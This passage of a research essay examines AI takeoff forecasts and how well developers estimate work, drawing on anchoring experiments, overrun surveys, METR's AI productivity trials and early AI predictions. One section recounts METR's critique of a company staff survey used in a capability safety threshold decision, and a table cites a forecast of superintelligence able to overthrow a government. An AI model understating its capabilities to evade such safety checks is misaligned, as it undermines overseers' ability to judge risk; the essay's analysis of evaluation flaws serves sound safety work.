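Sceptics rarely give a number of years, partly because many expect the acceleration to end early. Erdil and Barnett, whose argument Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise, think r is probably near or below one after allowing for experiments and data. Even if r started above one, they expect it would soon fall below one, so the whole acceleration would make software less than ten times as efficient. A tenfold gain is about 15 months of ordinary software progress, at one doubling every 4.5 months. A gain of that size would be noticeable, but far too small to take AI from the level of a good researcher to superintelligence.

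They also doubt that research will be among the first jobs AI takes over completely, because it requires a broad range of abilities. Other work might come first, and most of AI's economic value would then come from using it widely. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that research requires this range but expect companies to automate their own research early, because the companies have a strong incentive to do so and plenty of data on how their staff work.

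In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most expected AI to speed up research, then handle parts of it, and finally run the whole process, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

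Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles, such as AI's inability to recognise an important new idea. People at the companies said they had seen earlier objections proved false. Sceptics replied that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. The division wasn't complete, though. One researcher at a leading company rejected the picture of a machine that suddenly starts working one day, and said that "to me, it seems much more gradual".

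Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed and 25 accepted, so those 25 may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured. They are good evidence that informed people disagreed in 2025, but we can't use them to estimate how many researchers now expect a short takeoff, or how short they expect it to be.

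### Dates and durations side by side

The forecasts in the table measure different things. In the rows that start in November 2026, the number is a waiting time from the day of the forecast, not the length of a takeoff.

| Forecast | Start | Finish | Length | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson for Open Philanthropy, 2023 | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate all of them | About 3 years (0.8–12.5) | AI that can do everything arrives by 2100 |
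| The same report | AI matches professionals at all cognitive tasks | AI far surpasses them | Less than a year | Davidson's own best guess |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year (3 months to over 70 years) | Coder arrives in March 2027; no growth in training compute |
| Davidson for Forethought, 2025 | Full automation of AI research | Three years of ordinary progress | 1 year, with a 50% chance | Early report of the estimate |
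| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Progress ten times as fast | About 17 months | r stays the same; no other bottleneck |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | AI beats top experts at nearly everything | About 2–7 months, inferred | No deliberate slowdown |
| Davidson's simple model, cited in the same update | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a year's wait | Software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration |
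| Christiano, as reported by thezvi | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | Up to a year's wait, with a 1 in 3 chance | No slowing down |

Most of these forecasts describe how long takeoff could take if companies moved as fast as possible. If governments or companies slow development down, a longer takeoff won't show that the forecasters misjudged the technology. Forecasts that start from full automation also leave out the time it takes to get there, which could be years.

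Even the most aggressive forecasts don't imply that the whole takeoff will be hard. If AI first gave researchers useful help in 2025 and surpasses the top experts at the end of 2027, the takeoff will have lasted two to three years, which counts as gradual progress.

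## What distorts developers' estimates when they are asked for them?

Much of the evidence behind these forecasts comes from asking people who build AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked researchers how fast they would work with less compute, and Anthropic asked its staff how much faster AI makes them. The clearest evidence on what distorts such answers comes from ordinary software projects, because an experimenter can ask many developers to estimate the same job and change only how the question is asked.

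### Numbers that pull an estimate

An *anchor* is a number that people hear before making an estimate and that pulls their estimate towards it. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, Aranda (2005) tested anchors on 23 people, most of them graduate students in computer science. The participants read 13 pages about a planned program for analysing foreign-trade statistics and estimated how many months it would take to deliver. The groups' versions differed only in one passage, where a manager at the client organisation, who admitted to having no experience, guessed two months, guessed 20 months, or made no guess.

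| Manager's guess | Participants | Mean estimate | Mean among those who had estimated real projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 9 | 6.8 months | 7.8 months |
| None | 6 | 8.3 months | 9.0 months |
| 20 months | 8 | 17.4 months | 17.8 months |

The 20-month guess roughly doubled the estimates. The gap between the high and low groups was very large, at about two standard deviations, or twice the typical spread within a group. The two-month guess made little difference compared with no guess, and with so few people that difference could be due to chance. Aranda suggests that people who hear no number may be optimistic anyway.

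Participants also said how far off their estimates might be, 26% on average, but these margins didn't make up for the anchor's effect. The longest durations the two-month group allowed for averaged 8.7 months, while the shortest the 20-month group allowed for averaged 12.8 months.

Professionals react similarly. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) reports an anchoring effect of about 1.2 standard deviations, and 0.7 among developers who had attended a workshop on biases. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes experiments by the psychologist Erik Løhre with 381 professional developers. Developers who were asked whether a library system would take less than ten hours estimated 30 hours, against about 60 in a group that heard no number. Others were asked whether a map application would take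 less than 1,000 hours, and nearly all said yes. This group then estimated 160 hours on average, four times as much as the group without an anchor.

Customers supply anchors all the time. In 2004 Magne Jørgensen and Dag Sjøberg reported that developers' estimates moved strongly towards what a customer expected, although the developers knew the customer had no competence to judge. Asked afterwards, they said the expectation had affected them only a little or not at all. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, describe a later experiment with expectations that ranged from high to absurd:

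| Customer's expectation | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| 800 hours | 300 hours |
| None | 160 hours |
| 40 hours | 100 hours |
| 4 hours | 60 hours |

The experimenters told everyone to disregard the customer's figure. A figure of four hours was obviously impossible, yet it lowered the estimates even more than a figure of 40 hours did. So we can't assume that experts will ignore a number they think is silly.

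An estimator's own previous answer can have a similar effect. In another experiment in *Time Predictions*, developers who had just estimated a large task gave a median of 195 hours for a medium-sized one, while those who had just estimated a small task gave a median of 95 hours for the same work. Takeoff forecasters are usually asked about a chain of milestones, so the order of the questions could matter. Someone who has just predicted the automated coder within a few months might give a shorter time to superintelligence than someone who considered superintelligence first. The year in the title of *AI 2027* probably also influences people who work in the field.

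### Weaker effects in real companies

Most of these experiments gave people little time and no stake in the answer. Aranda (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, reviews a more realistic test by Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad. They paid 46 outsourcing companies from various countries to estimate the same five projects, and randomly gave each company either the original specifications or altered ones. The alterations were:

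- a shorter text with the same content;
- a remark about how little work the system being replaced had taken;
- the client's unrealistic hope for a low cost;
- a short development period, starting a few months later.

The effects were much smaller than those of similar changes in the laboratory. Most seemed to be present but were often too weak to be statistically significant. Aranda, who produced one of the laboratory findings, accepts that laboratory experiments can show that a bias exists but not how much it matters in practice.

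However, information that matters for a project but misleads people about the amount of work could still have a large effect on the companies' estimates. Jørgensen and Grimstad's *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort* distinguishes this from completely irrelevant information, which had little influence. According to *Time Predictions*, a short deadline had the strongest effect. Companies that had to finish within three weeks of starting estimated fewer hours of work, although a tight schedule should increase the total because it requires more people, who then spend more time coordinating.

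An emoji poll on Slack is closer to laboratory conditions than a forecast that someone has worked on for months, which is closer to field conditions, so the large laboratory effects are a better guide to quick staff polls than to the AI Futures Project's dates. But the deadline result applies to careful forecasters too. If a company has announced when it wants an automated researcher, its engineers can't treat the date as irrelevant, since it affects budgets and staffing, even though it reflects what the company wants more than how hard the research is.

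### "How long?" or "how much?"

You can ask developers how long a given piece of work will take or how much they will get done in a given time. The answers should agree. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik used both kinds of question with 54 employees of a web-development company. Half estimated the total hours for a small system. The others first estimated how many of its required functions the company could deliver in a week of about 30 hours of work, then estimated the hours for the rest.

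The median total was 220 hours for the first group and 85 for the second. People who had pictured the first week assumed about ten hours per function for that week and 13 for later weeks, whereas the other group's answers implied 28. Nobody built the system, so the true figure is unknown. But the 46 outsourcing companies had given a median of 190 hours for almost the same specification, so 85 was probably far too low. A repeat with other developers gave medians of 200 and 120 hours, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

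Estimates seem to depend on the length of the period people consider first. When students estimated how long a friend would need to copy 24 pages by hand, the median was 270 minutes among those who began by considering the first half hour and 420 among those who began with the first two hours. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik suspect that the short period acts as an anchor, and that people carry the optimistic rate they assume for it over to the rest of the job.

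*To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes*, by Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen, compared large and small amounts more directly. Fradera (2011) summarises the experiments in *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed or time*. Students estimated either how long it would take to read two or 32 pages, or how much they could read in three or 48 minutes. When asked for a time, they gave estimates that implied faster reading for the longer text, but when asked for an amount, their estimates implied faster reading in the shorter period. One explanation is that people treat small amounts as larger than they are and large amounts as smaller, whether the amounts are pages or minutes.

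The same team gave 94 IT professionals the description of a real past project. They expected a developer to be more productive over 20 hours than over 100, but showed no such difference when the researchers fixed the amount of work, so only half of the student result was replicated. Because the group as a whole overestimated how productive the project had been, the answers for the short period were the least accurate.

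Takeoff forecasts use both forms of the question. The AI 2027 forecast fixes the work and estimates how many years people would need for it, while Davidson later fixed the period at one year and estimated how many years of ordinary progress would fit into it. If the student results held at this scale, people would underestimate the time needed for a huge step, such as the one the AI 2027 forecast puts at 95 years of human-only work, and overestimate what could happen in a short period. Both mistakes would make a takeoff look faster. This is a long extrapolation from a study of reading a book, so I would use it as a reason to ask both questions and compare the answers, rather than to correct the estimates.

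The form of the question also affects surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a fixed chance of being reached, such as 50%, and asked others for the chance that it would be reached within a fixed number of years. The second group's answers implied later dates. In the developer experiments, by contrast, fixing the time made people more optimistic. This may be because the surveys ask for a probability and the experiments ask for an amount of work.

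The wording of the milestone had a larger effect. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the milestone was automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. The 69-year gap is much longer than any takeoff discussed so far. Perhaps respondents pictured a task as something short and well defined, but an occupation as everything a person does at work, including dealing with colleagues and responsibilities.

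### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Wording matters even more when a company uses a survey to decide whether a model is safe. By early 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

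METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. One was that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was 1%, so such answers can't support the claim that a risk is very low.

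The framing also suggested which answer the company expected. The survey's opening described it as one of the main inputs for deciding whether ASL-4, a stricter level of Anthropic's safety rules, applied for AI research. The table with the central question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might anchor employees towards understating what the model could do.

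Five of the 16 initially gave an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, and reported that they had either been judging a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. That may be true, and METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, saw no reason to think the company had pressed them hard. But nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misread the question in the opposite direction. If both groups contained some confused people, correcting only one group would bias the total even if every conversation was fair.

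One of the five participants never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic then stated that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that the company had counted the missing answer as a no, and expected it to correct this. METR also doubted that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because developers' judgements had proved unreliable in its earlier experiments.

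METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly for other reasons, including its own tests and months of public use without reports that the model had automated a field of research. So the conclusion was probably right, but the survey did little to support it. The survey's faults would push answers down, whereas loose questions about personal productivity probably push them up, so it isn't safe to assume that staff at AI companies always exaggerate.

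### The planning fallacy

People can give optimistic estimates even when the question is neutral. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term *planning fallacy* for people's belief that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested this on 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses (*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, 1994).

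The students predicted when they would hand in their theses, and when they would do so if everything went as well or as badly as possible.

| Prediction | Mean days predicted | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

They actually took 55.5 days on average. That figure leaves out four students who hadn't finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later, so the true delay was longer. Fewer than half finished even by their worst-case date. But students who predicted a later date usually did finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. Optimistic developers may therefore be quite good at predicting which feature will come first while getting all the dates wrong.

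Part of the optimism in ordinary projects may come from what people mean by an estimate. Aranda's thesis cites the software consultant Tom DeMarco, who thought developers by default give the earliest date that isn't impossible. A manager who asks for an estimate may want a date with an 80% chance of being met. This difference in meaning can't explain the students' error, since Buehler and colleagues asked them separately for an accurate prediction and for the most optimistic one.

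In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. They mostly described how they would do the task and seldom mentioned how long similar tasks had taken. When they did recall past delays, they blamed unusual outside events that they didn't expect to happen again. The optimism disappeared when the researchers told participants to connect their past experience with the prediction, which is good evidence that neglecting that experience caused the optimism. People who predicted someone else's completion time overestimated it.

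That difference resembles the division in Field and colleagues' interviews between optimistic company researchers and more sceptical academics. The same bias could explain the division, but company researchers also see unreleased results, so they may know more. The planning fallacy also fits some parts of AI development better than others. Building a tool or running a planned series of experiments is much like finishing a thesis. But developers often haven't planned the abilities a model has after training step by step, so they can be surprised by how early an ability appears as well as by how late.

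Outsiders aren't always more cautious than the people doing the work. *Time Predictions* describes a study in which teams predicted how long they would need to build a Lego model, counting every member's minutes. Teams of two predicted 23 minutes and took 36, while teams of four predicted 30 and took 53. Outside judges thought the larger teams would need less total time than the smaller ones, apparently because they thought about the benefits of cooperation and forgot the time that coordination takes. Forecasts of a short takeoff often depend on what thousands of AI copies could achieve together. AI copies may coordinate better than people do, but people's guesses about large teams seem to err towards optimism.

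### Honest error and incentives

In these experiments, the students had no obvious reason to mislead the interviewer, and Jørgensen and Grimstad paid the companies for their estimates without letting them compete for the work. The errors therefore show what happens when people are trying to be accurate. Outside experiments, an estimate can also win a contract or attract money. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large public projects may deliberately understate the time and cost to get approval.

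It can be hard to tell whether anchoring or incentives distorted an estimate. *Time Predictions* describes a Norwegian public agency that announced a budget of €25 million when it invited bids for a software project. The bids were close to that amount, the actual cost reached about €80 million, and the agency eventually cancelled the project. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen present this as anchoring, but companies that wanted the contract also had a good reason not to bid far above the budget, even if their engineers privately expected the project to cost more.

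Competition can also produce optimism even when every estimate is honest. Suppose a job will take 100 weeks, and three companies estimate 70, 100 and 130 weeks. Their average is exactly right, but a client who wants the work done quickly will hire the first company, and the project will run 30 weeks late. Investors who choose among AI companies by how soon each expects to reach its goals would make the same mistake.

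Other AI developers, like Anthropic, have incentives to give both early and late estimates. An early date for superhuman AI can please investors and support calls for a slowdown, and it may attract staff who want to be there when it happens. However, a company with a real lead might prefer its competitors to think progress is slow. The prospect of stricter safety obligations also gave Anthropic a reason to prefer low answers in its staff survey.

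Comparing what people say under different incentives is a better test of an estimate than looking for a motive, because a motive can be found for any forecast and doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. If a company's engineers gave much later dates in private than its executives gave to investors, that would point to incentives. If both gave the same dates and both were wrong, honest error would be more likely. Anthropic's private and public risk reports from August allow a small test of this kind. The public version was more definite, but the central estimates hardly differed.

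Incentives can also affect who gives the estimates. Aranda mentions research in which managers thought better of people who gave narrow ranges that turned out wrong than of people who gave wide ranges that turned out right. Over time, a company that promotes the first group will get more confident estimates than the facts justify. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are probably also more likely to join an AI company. An anonymous survey would make it safer for employees to disagree with their managers, but it wouldn't reach people who never applied because they expected slower progress.

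## How accurate have software developers' estimates been?

Experiments on bias show which way a question can push an estimate, but not how far off estimates are in ordinary work. Surveys of software projects have measured this since the 1980s by comparing recorded estimates with actual results. The estimates were more accurate than the industry's reputation suggests, except in a minority of projects that went very badly wrong.

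### The typical overrun

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) compared ten surveys from six Western countries and concluded that 60–80% of projects go over budget or finish late, with an average overrun of 30–40% in cost or effort. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, an IEEE Software article republished by InfoQ, puts the average at around 30% and finds that accuracy has changed little since the 1980s.

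None of these surveys used a random sample, and none got replies from more than about half of the people contacted. Most answers came from managers, who may have understated the overruns on their own projects.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen looked at studies from many fields and found that predictions of working time are typically off by 20–30%, in either direction. They found no general tendency towards optimism, partly because people often overestimate how long small tasks will take. But for software projects of at least 100 hours, the median overrun was about 20%.

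A 30% error would hardly matter for a takeoff forecast, because it would only turn ten months into 13, and the forecasts differ from one another by far more than that. But Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also found that large errors occur mainly when people have little experience with the kind of work they are predicting. Most software projects resemble earlier ones, but nobody has yet built a superhuman AI researcher.

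### The extreme cases

A task estimated at two hours can run six hours over, but it can finish at most two hours early. Large errors are therefore nearly always overruns, and a few of them can dominate an average.

In a Dutch survey that Moløkken and Jørgensen include, 70% of projects went over budget, but only 28% did so by 10% or more. Among projects that took more than 200 person-months, 55% went over by at least 10%. Most of the surveys found that bigger projects had larger and more frequent overruns, although one found no difference.

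Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported in 2011 on 1,471 information-technology projects. The average cost overrun was 27%, close to the figure in the older surveys. But about one project in six overran by an average of 200%. Those projects alone would add 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the rest must have come in slightly under budget on average. A manager who adds 27% to every budget will therefore usually have money left over, but will have far too little when a project goes badly wrong.

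The tail matters even more for a plan with many steps. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each of which most likely takes one month but has a one-in-five chance of taking six. The most likely times add up to ten months, but each step takes two months on average, so the whole plan takes 20 months on average and has only an 11% chance of finishing in ten. A takeoff forecast that adds up the most likely time for each milestone would underestimate the total in the same way. The AI 2027 forecast avoided this by simulating the steps together.

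### Why the Standish figures are disputed

The best-known figure for software overruns, an average cost overrun of 189%, is much higher than any of these. It comes from the 1994 CHAOS report by the Standish Group, a consultancy. Government reports and many researchers repeated the number, but *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, by Jørgensen and Moløkken, gives several reasons to doubt it.

The first is that nobody outside the company knows what it means. Standish's publications describe it in three incompatible ways. In one, projects exceed their estimates by 189%. In another, they cost 189% of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89%. The third includes cancelled projects, without explaining how they can have a final cost. Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from the report's breakdown of overruns and got about 89%.

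Even 89% is far above the roughly 33% in comparable surveys. Standish left successful projects out of the average, which explains part of the difference. But these made up only 16% of the total, so counting them as exactly on budget would lower the figure to about 70–75%. The questionnaire also seems to have had no category for projects that cost less than planned.

The choice of projects may matter more. According to a later edition of the report, Standish had asked executives "to share failure stories". If so, the survey measured how badly failed projects fail. Standish refused to explain how it had selected the projects, saying that this would give its business away.

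Standish's later surveys gave average overruns of 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998, 45% in 2000 and 43% in 2002. A more representative choice of projects would explain the halving between 1996 and 1998 better than a real improvement across the whole industry. Jørgensen and Moløkken can't prove that the original figure was wrong, because Standish hasn't released the data. But believing it did some harm. One project that cost about two and a half times its estimate received a fairly favourable review because its overrun was below the supposed industry average.

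### What the records leave out

Even careful records cover only the projects that someone decided to start, and clients tend to choose optimistic bids. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which 35 software companies bid for the same project. The 17 companies that had first taken part in a preliminary study of the work bid about 70% more on average than the others. Companies with experience of similar projects bid about 60% more than those without. A client who takes the cheapest offer may therefore choose the company that knows least about the job.

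In another project, however, the company with by far the lowest estimate, 18% of the median, finished on time and did good work. A very low estimate can come from unusual skill as well as from ignorance, and it is hard to tell which before the work begins.

AI companies probably face the same problem when they choose which features to build. Managers will prefer the ones that look quick, including many whose difficulty researchers underestimated, so the features a company announces will tend to run late.

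Records can also make estimates look better than they were, for example when the result is compared with a late estimate. A report on 31 large Norwegian road projects found no average overrun against the budgets set when work began, but the projects cost 53% more on average than the figures parliament had seen when deciding whether to build the roads. Someone checking an AI company's forecasts faces the same choice between the first and last dates the company gave.

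Estimates can also become more accurate because people change the work to fit them. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a company that began paying project leaders a bonus for accurate estimates. Accuracy improved greatly within a year, but productivity fell. The leaders had raised their estimates to amounts they were almost sure not to exceed, then spent the spare time on extra testing, training and documentation. The company soon dropped the bonus.

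When an estimate is too low, developers may cut quality or leave things out. In one experiment, programmers made more errors when the experimenters set the estimate 40% below what their earlier work suggested. None of the surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed included users' reports of whether they had received everything in the original plan, so some projects that finished on time may have delivered less than planned. An AI company could likewise meet its date for an automated researcher by accepting a weaker system. The company's record of accuracy is informative only if it defined the system before giving the date.

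### Ranges that are too narrow

Developers can allow for uncertainty by giving a range instead of a single number. The *hit rate* is the share of these ranges that contain the true value. If people give ranges with 90% confidence, their hit rate should be about 90%.

For *Better Sure than Safe?* (2004), Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken examined more than 100 real projects at six organisations, looking for some on which to test this. About 30% of the projects had minimum and maximum estimates for individual activities, but only three had recorded the actual effort in a way that allowed a comparison. Few of these developers therefore had the information they needed to learn from their mistakes.

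The table combines their results with others that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report.

| Who gave the ranges | Stated confidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals on three industrial projects | A value outside is "very unlikely" | 21%, 33% and 44% |
| Students on 13 team projects | 90% | 62% |
| Students on a programming assignment | 98% | 57% |
| 20 professionals, each estimating one past project | 90% | 10% |
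| The same professionals in five teams | 90% | 40% |

The estimates for the three industrial projects as a whole were off by only 6%, 13% and 15%. Errors on separate activities can cancel out in a total, so people can predict a total well and still be badly overconfident about its parts. On one project, the average range for a 100-hour activity was 35 hours wide, but it would have needed to be about 300 hours wide to contain 90% of the results.

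The two rows for the 20 professionals come from a single project, which took about 2,400 hours. If that project ran unusually long, the hit rates understate the professionals' usual accuracy. But all 20 gave a most likely figure below 2,400 hours, and the average was 1,088. The teams did better than the individuals because their estimates were higher, while their ranges were no wider.

Technical knowledge didn't seem to help. Two of the five managers responsible for contracts and customers gave a range that contained the true figure, but none of the five software developers or five project managers did. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the developers listed the parts of the job in detail and added them up, which left out the parts they hadn't thought of. The groups are too small to establish a difference between roles, but the result is a reason not to assume that the engineers closest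 to a system will give the best estimate of when it will be ready.

Part of the problem is that people don't adjust the width of a range to match the confidence level. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 students in four groups to estimate a programming task and give a range they were 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% confident in, depending on the group. The 99% ranges should have been about four times as wide as the 50% ranges, but all four groups gave almost the same width. So when a developer calls a range "90% certain", that confidence level may have had little to do with how they chose the range. As a rough rule for software work, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen expect the true value to fall between a developer's minimum and maximum 50–70% of the time, whatever confidence the developer states.

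Feedback improves developers' estimated ranges, but slowly. In one study, professionals gave 90% ranges for 30 tasks that other developers had already done, and learned the true figure after each one. Their ranges contained the true figure for 64% of the first ten tasks, 70% of the next ten and 81% of the last ten, so they were still overconfident after 20 rounds of feedback.

People seem to learn less from their own work than from other people's. In another study, developers estimated and completed five tasks each and remained strongly overconfident. A separate group, who each saw one developer's estimates and results for the first three tasks, judged the uncertainty of that developer's last two estimates very accurately. For AI, this favours letting outsiders who can see a company's past estimates judge how far to trust its new ones. Forecasters of superhuman AI get much less feedback than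 either group, since most of their milestones haven't happened yet.

Some takeoff forecasts, such as Kokotajlo and Lifland's for superintelligence, give ranges that are wide enough, but readers may remember only the central estimate.

### METR's trial of AI tools

Estimates of how much AI helps are a special case because they compare actual work with a hypothetical alternative. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested such estimates in a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour.

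The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do on these projects, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available between February and June 2025.

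The table converts the results into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts' prediction | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 minutes |
| Developers' prediction before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

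AI increased the time developers took by 19%, though the size of the slowdown is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). After using the tools for months, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Tasks with AI had taken them about one and a half times as long as they thought.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could add little to what they knew. Becker and colleagues caution that AI could have been a great help on new projects or unfamiliar code, even in early 2025.

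The same developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, though they misjudged how AI affected the time tasks took. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not the developers could use AI.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

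METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

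Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves no time on seven of them but cuts each of the other three to one hour. The total falls from 100 hours to 73, a saving of 27%. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the trial will show no saving.

The true speedup is therefore probably larger than METR measured, but nobody knows by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the data, estimates a speedup of about 20% using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models cause "material acceleration". This is a more confident claim than METR's detailed account makes, which calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

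A developer's refusal to work without AI doesn't prove a large speedup either. One such developer compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. But people may prefer an Uber because it is less tiring, even when traffic makes it slow. Similarly, some developers in the first trial found working with AI less tiring, although it took them longer.

The effect is also harder to measure because many developers now give a task to an AI agent and do something else while they wait, so they struggle to say how long each task took. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, tasks that developers can't choose, and records of how they use AI in practice.

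### What developers can judge about themselves

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that are now well out of date, so it is a poor estimate of AI's effect in late 2026. The gap between the speed developers believed they had worked at and their measured speed is more lasting evidence, because better tools don't remove its likely cause. A developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long the other way would have taken. Someone who watches an AI write a page of code in seconds can easily forget the half hour spent correcting it.

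But we can't use the trial's result to correct other estimates. It covered 16 people in an unusual setting, where the true effect was small enough for them to get its direction wrong. Developers are much less likely to make that mistake about a tool that does a day's work in an hour. If Anthropic's staff overestimated AI's effect by the same factor of 1.5, the twelvefold productivity gain they reported would still be eightfold, so that error would explain less than half of the gap between their figure and METR's twofold estimate for the company.

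## How accurate have predictions by AI developers and forecasters been?

The earliest predictions of when a thinking machine would be built were wrong by decades. Nobody had built anything like one at the time, whereas most developers who estimate how long an ordinary program will take have built something similar before, which helps to keep their typical error to 20–30%.

The best-known early prediction is by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* dates the sentence to 1965 and Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960, but the prediction failed on either date. Muehlhauser points out that Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment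 and serving customers face to face, so he may not have meant a machine with the full range of human abilities. But people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines are able to do, so the technical claim was still far too early. In 1957 Simon had also predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years for one to beat the reigning champion.

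In 1962, I. J. Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

In 1970 *Life* magazine published a famous forecast of how long a takeoff would take. It quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which would reach genius level a few months later and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Minsky vehemently denied having said this. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and greatly exaggerates what a robot at Stanford could do, so the quotation is poor evidence of what anyone in the field believed.

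Many people who knew the field were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Fifty years later, in 2022, few people would have said that computers had reached that level, so the 42% were right. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, heard Minsky's optimistic bets in 1961 and asked, "Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser thinks that 15 hours of talking to the leading optimists might have convinced him at the time, but that more than 40 hours of study would probably have brought him closer to Pierce's view.

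According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Moravec wrote this 25 years later, so McCarthy's actual plan may have been less definite. Ten years after the project began, no one was close to building such a machine, and a critical report led the British government to end its support for AI research at all but two universities. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, but it didn't produce them either. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow problem. Some of these worked well, so the people who expected useful products from AI were right. One system that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year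 by 1986.

### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. Predictions 50 years apart were common. About a third of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, both among predictions classed as expert (21 of 62) and among the rest (13 of 33). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

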